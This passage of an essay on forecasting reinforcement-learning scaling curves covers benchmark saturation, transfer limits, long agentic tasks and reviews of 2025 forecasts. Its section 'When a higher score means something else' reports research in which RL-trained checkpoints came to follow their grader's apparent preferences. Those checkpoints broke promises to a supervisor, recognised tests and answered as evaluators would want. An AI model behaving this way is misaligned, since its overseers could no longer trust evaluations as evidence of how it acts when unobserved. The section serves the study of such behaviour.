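A curve can also flatten because few of the benchmark's questions are still hard for the model. If a model already solves half of the problems every time, its total score can rise only half as fast as its score on the other half. If 3% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores 97%. A sigmoid fits the flattening well in both cases, but its ceiling depends more on the benchmark than on the model.

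Replacing a saturated benchmark makes further improvement measurable, but a forecaster cannot simply join the new curve to the old one, because the new test has its own starting score, midpoint and exponent. Curves can differ even between two subjects within one run. When Khatri and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and code together, the fitted exponent was 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for code, although the ceilings were close, at 0.595 and 0.615. Code was still improving while mathematics was levelling off.

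In both of those subjects, a program can check the answer. Most work has no such checker, and skill gained on checkable problems may not carry over to it. Cheng and colleagues give two small examples from their model trained on mathematics. When told to look up five facts about axolotls with a software tool, the base model issued one correct request and stopped. After RL, the model issued the same request, but then asked for the tool's output, invented further steps and repeated the request, which made the answer wrong. In another test, the base model rejected a statement that *First for Women* began publication before *Arthur's Magazine*, but the trained model accepted it, even though the background text dated *Arthur's Magazine* to the 1840s.

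Single examples like these show how a loss can happen but are weak evidence of how common it is. On the broader trend, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. If this is right, forecasts that apply a curve from contest mathematics to management, medicine or research judgement will be too high, and the error will grow with the length of the forecast. Epoch AI had listed the same uncertainty in 2025. A forecaster could reduce it by plotting human ratings of open-ended work against RL compute, but none of the large published RL curves does this.

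### Longer tasks, fewer rewards

Developers increasingly train models as agents that work for hours before anyone can tell whether they succeeded, so each reward takes far more compute. A budget of 10 billion generated tokens allows a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, but only 10,000 attempts of a million tokens each, or 625 groups of 16.

Adding processors cannot remove all of the delay from waiting for attempts to finish. Suppose an attempt takes five hours and training needs 1,000 updates. If every update had to wait for attempts by the latest version of the model, the run would last 5,000 hours, or about seven months. Khatri and colleagues let the model move up to eight updates ahead while attempts finish, which would cut this run to 26 days. Letting it move much further ahead would mean learning from badly outdated attempts. A curve fitted on short tasks, where each GPU-hour yields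 about the same number of updates, does not account for this limit.

Longer tasks do not necessarily make the curve shallower. In Hilton and colleagues' digit-labelling task, longer delays between actions and rewards hardly changed the exponent. They shifted the curve to the right, so a forecaster could correct for task length with a single constant. But the delay was fixed within each run, whereas developers tend to assign longer tasks as the models improve. The shift then grows over the project and flattens the measured curve, as lengthening answers also do. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) proposes matching the number of turns an agent takes in training to its current ability instead of always allowing the maximum. This would save compute early on but make the compute axis harder to interpret.

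### When a higher score means something else

An accurate forecast of a model's score may still be a poor guide to how the model will behave. During RL, a model can raise its reward by doing the intended task or by working out what the grader rewards. The scaling curve is the same either way, as long as doing the task and satisfying the grader coincide.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their graders. They took checkpoints from a capabilities-focused RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then received a coding task that they could complete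 only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

By late in the run, the model's honesty depended heavily on the grader's apparent preferences. In a broader test with 14 coding evaluations, the documents described harmless preferences, such as one style of quotation mark over another. The model's tendency to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers also rose during training in this test, while its choices between other parties changed comparatively little.

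These results come from a single RL run, and the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. As a side effect, training on the documents also lowered the earlier checkpoint's rate of broken promises, regardless of which preference the documents attributed to the grader. But the rise in the promise test is too large to be explained by sampling error, since each figure is based on about 300 attempts.

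An extrapolated pass-rate curve therefore predicts how a model will perform when it is graded. In the overoptimised RLHF runs described earlier, a better judge could reveal the fall in quality. But a model that tracks its grader may do well under any judge it recognises and behave differently when it believes nobody is grading. Højmark and colleagues found that some models already identify such tests and choose the answer they expect the evaluators to prefer.

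Broader training may not solve this. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model in which reasoning about reward works in every environment, while other learned habits work only in some. In this model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, even if it was very rare at the start. The boundary between the conditions where it becomes dominant and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes. The essay presents this as a hypothesis about real training. If it holds, adding varied environments to improve transfer could also widen the gap between graded and ungraded behaviour.

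### Two forecasts from 2025

Two well-known predictions about RL scaling can be partly checked against events since 2025. In *How far can reasoning models scale?* (May 2025), Epoch AI argued that RL compute would reach the scale of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, and then grow only as fast as total training compute.

Epoch AI estimated that the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 used about 6 × 10^23 operations and that the largest training runs used over 10^26, roughly 170 times as many. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months and total compute grew fourfold a year, RL compute would catch up in 8 to 15 months.

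The gap seems to have closed sooner at xAI, if the company's unlabelled Grok 4 chart, shown two months after the forecast, is a fair guide. There are no public figures for OpenAI or Anthropic. The forecast's second part, that growth would then slow to fourfold a year, remains untested because no company has published its RL compute for a series of models.

Epoch AI added that progress in reasoning models might also slow, but that better data and algorithms could keep it fast. Progress did not visibly slow in 2026. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

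That gain is much larger than we would expect from RL compute alone. If RL compute grows fourfold a year, it grows about 2.2-fold in seven months. In OpenAI's o1 chart, ten times the RL compute doubles the odds of success. At that rate, the success rate would have risen from 23% to 28%. Either RL compute grew much faster, or its returns were better than on o1's mathematics problems, or most of the improvement came from elsewhere. We can't tell which from the published figures, and staff may also have learned to delegate more suitable tasks.

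Comparisons between frontier models rarely isolate one cause, because a new model usually has a different pretrained base, new training problems, a better recipe, a larger thinking budget and better tools, all at once. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, for example, attributes o1's large lead over GPT-4o to a new training method rather than to much more training compute. Isolating the effect of RL compute would require checkpoints from one run, tested with the same tools and thinking budget. Companies have such data but have published only a few charts.

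The same difficulty affects Ord's October 2025 claim that companies would soon be unable to scale RL without greatly increasing total training compute. The arithmetic is sound for any company whose RL compute matches its pretraining compute. It applied less well to DeepSeek's V3.2, where post-training used roughly a tenth as much compute as pretraining, so a tenfold increase in post-training would only about double total compute.

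Ord also expected progress to slow, though in replies to critics he said his main claim was only that additional compute would contribute less to progress than before. That claim depended on pretraining having stalled, but pretraining loss then fell much faster in 2026. His warning about how much compute further RL would require has held up better than the conclusions he drew from it about AI progress.

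### What a forecaster can do

A useful forecast should first state the range of compute the fit covers, the furthest point at which anyone tested it, and the model, problems and recipe involved. It should also give the share of the fitted gain that the run has already achieved. A run that has achieved 90% of that gain supports a claim about its ceiling, but for a run near the midpoint, it is more accurate to report that performance is still improving and the limit is unknown than to give a number.

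Fitting several kinds of curve shows how much a forecast depends on the choice of formula. With the two sigmoids from the opening example and a straight line fitted around the lower curve's midpoint, the predictions range from 0.66 to 0.80 at 100,000 GPU-hours and from 0.70 to 0.96 at a million. An honest forecast gives the whole range, which is tolerable at ten times the compute but of little use at a hundred times. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a more flexible formula and reports accurate extrapolations for agents playing StarPilot and for a model's error rate on contest mathematics as its chain of thought lengthens. But a flexible formula can also more easily fit the noise in a short run, so it needs the same tests on data kept out of the fit.

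A fitted ceiling should be reported with a range. Khatri and colleagues' search already tries many ceilings for every curve, so reporting all those that fit nearly as well as the best one would take almost no extra compute. In the opening example, the range would include both 0.70 and 0.90. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* uses another check, refitting its sigmoid without the last 10%, 20% and 30% of the data and after dropping half of the points at random. The ceiling varied by 1.1%. The paper still treats this check as a supplement to a long run rather than a substitute. That caution is justified, because leaving out the last 30% of evenly spaced data tests an extrapolation of only about 1.4 times.

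Improvements to the recipe need a separate estimate, which depends on whether they raise efficiency or the ceiling. Suppose a run on the lower curve, whose ceiling is 0.70, has reached 0.57 at 20,000 GPU-hours, and its developer plans to use four times the compute. The curve predicts 0.66. A recipe that is also twice as efficient has the same effect as using eight times the compute, which raises the prediction to 0.68. If the recipe instead raises the ceiling to 0.80, the prediction is 0.74, which no efficiency gain could reach under the old ceiling.

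Past model generations offer some evidence of how often ceilings rise, including the boundaries that Zhang, Jin and colleagues tracked. A company's published trend across several models probably already includes the gains from rising ceilings, so a forecaster who starts from that trend should not add them again.
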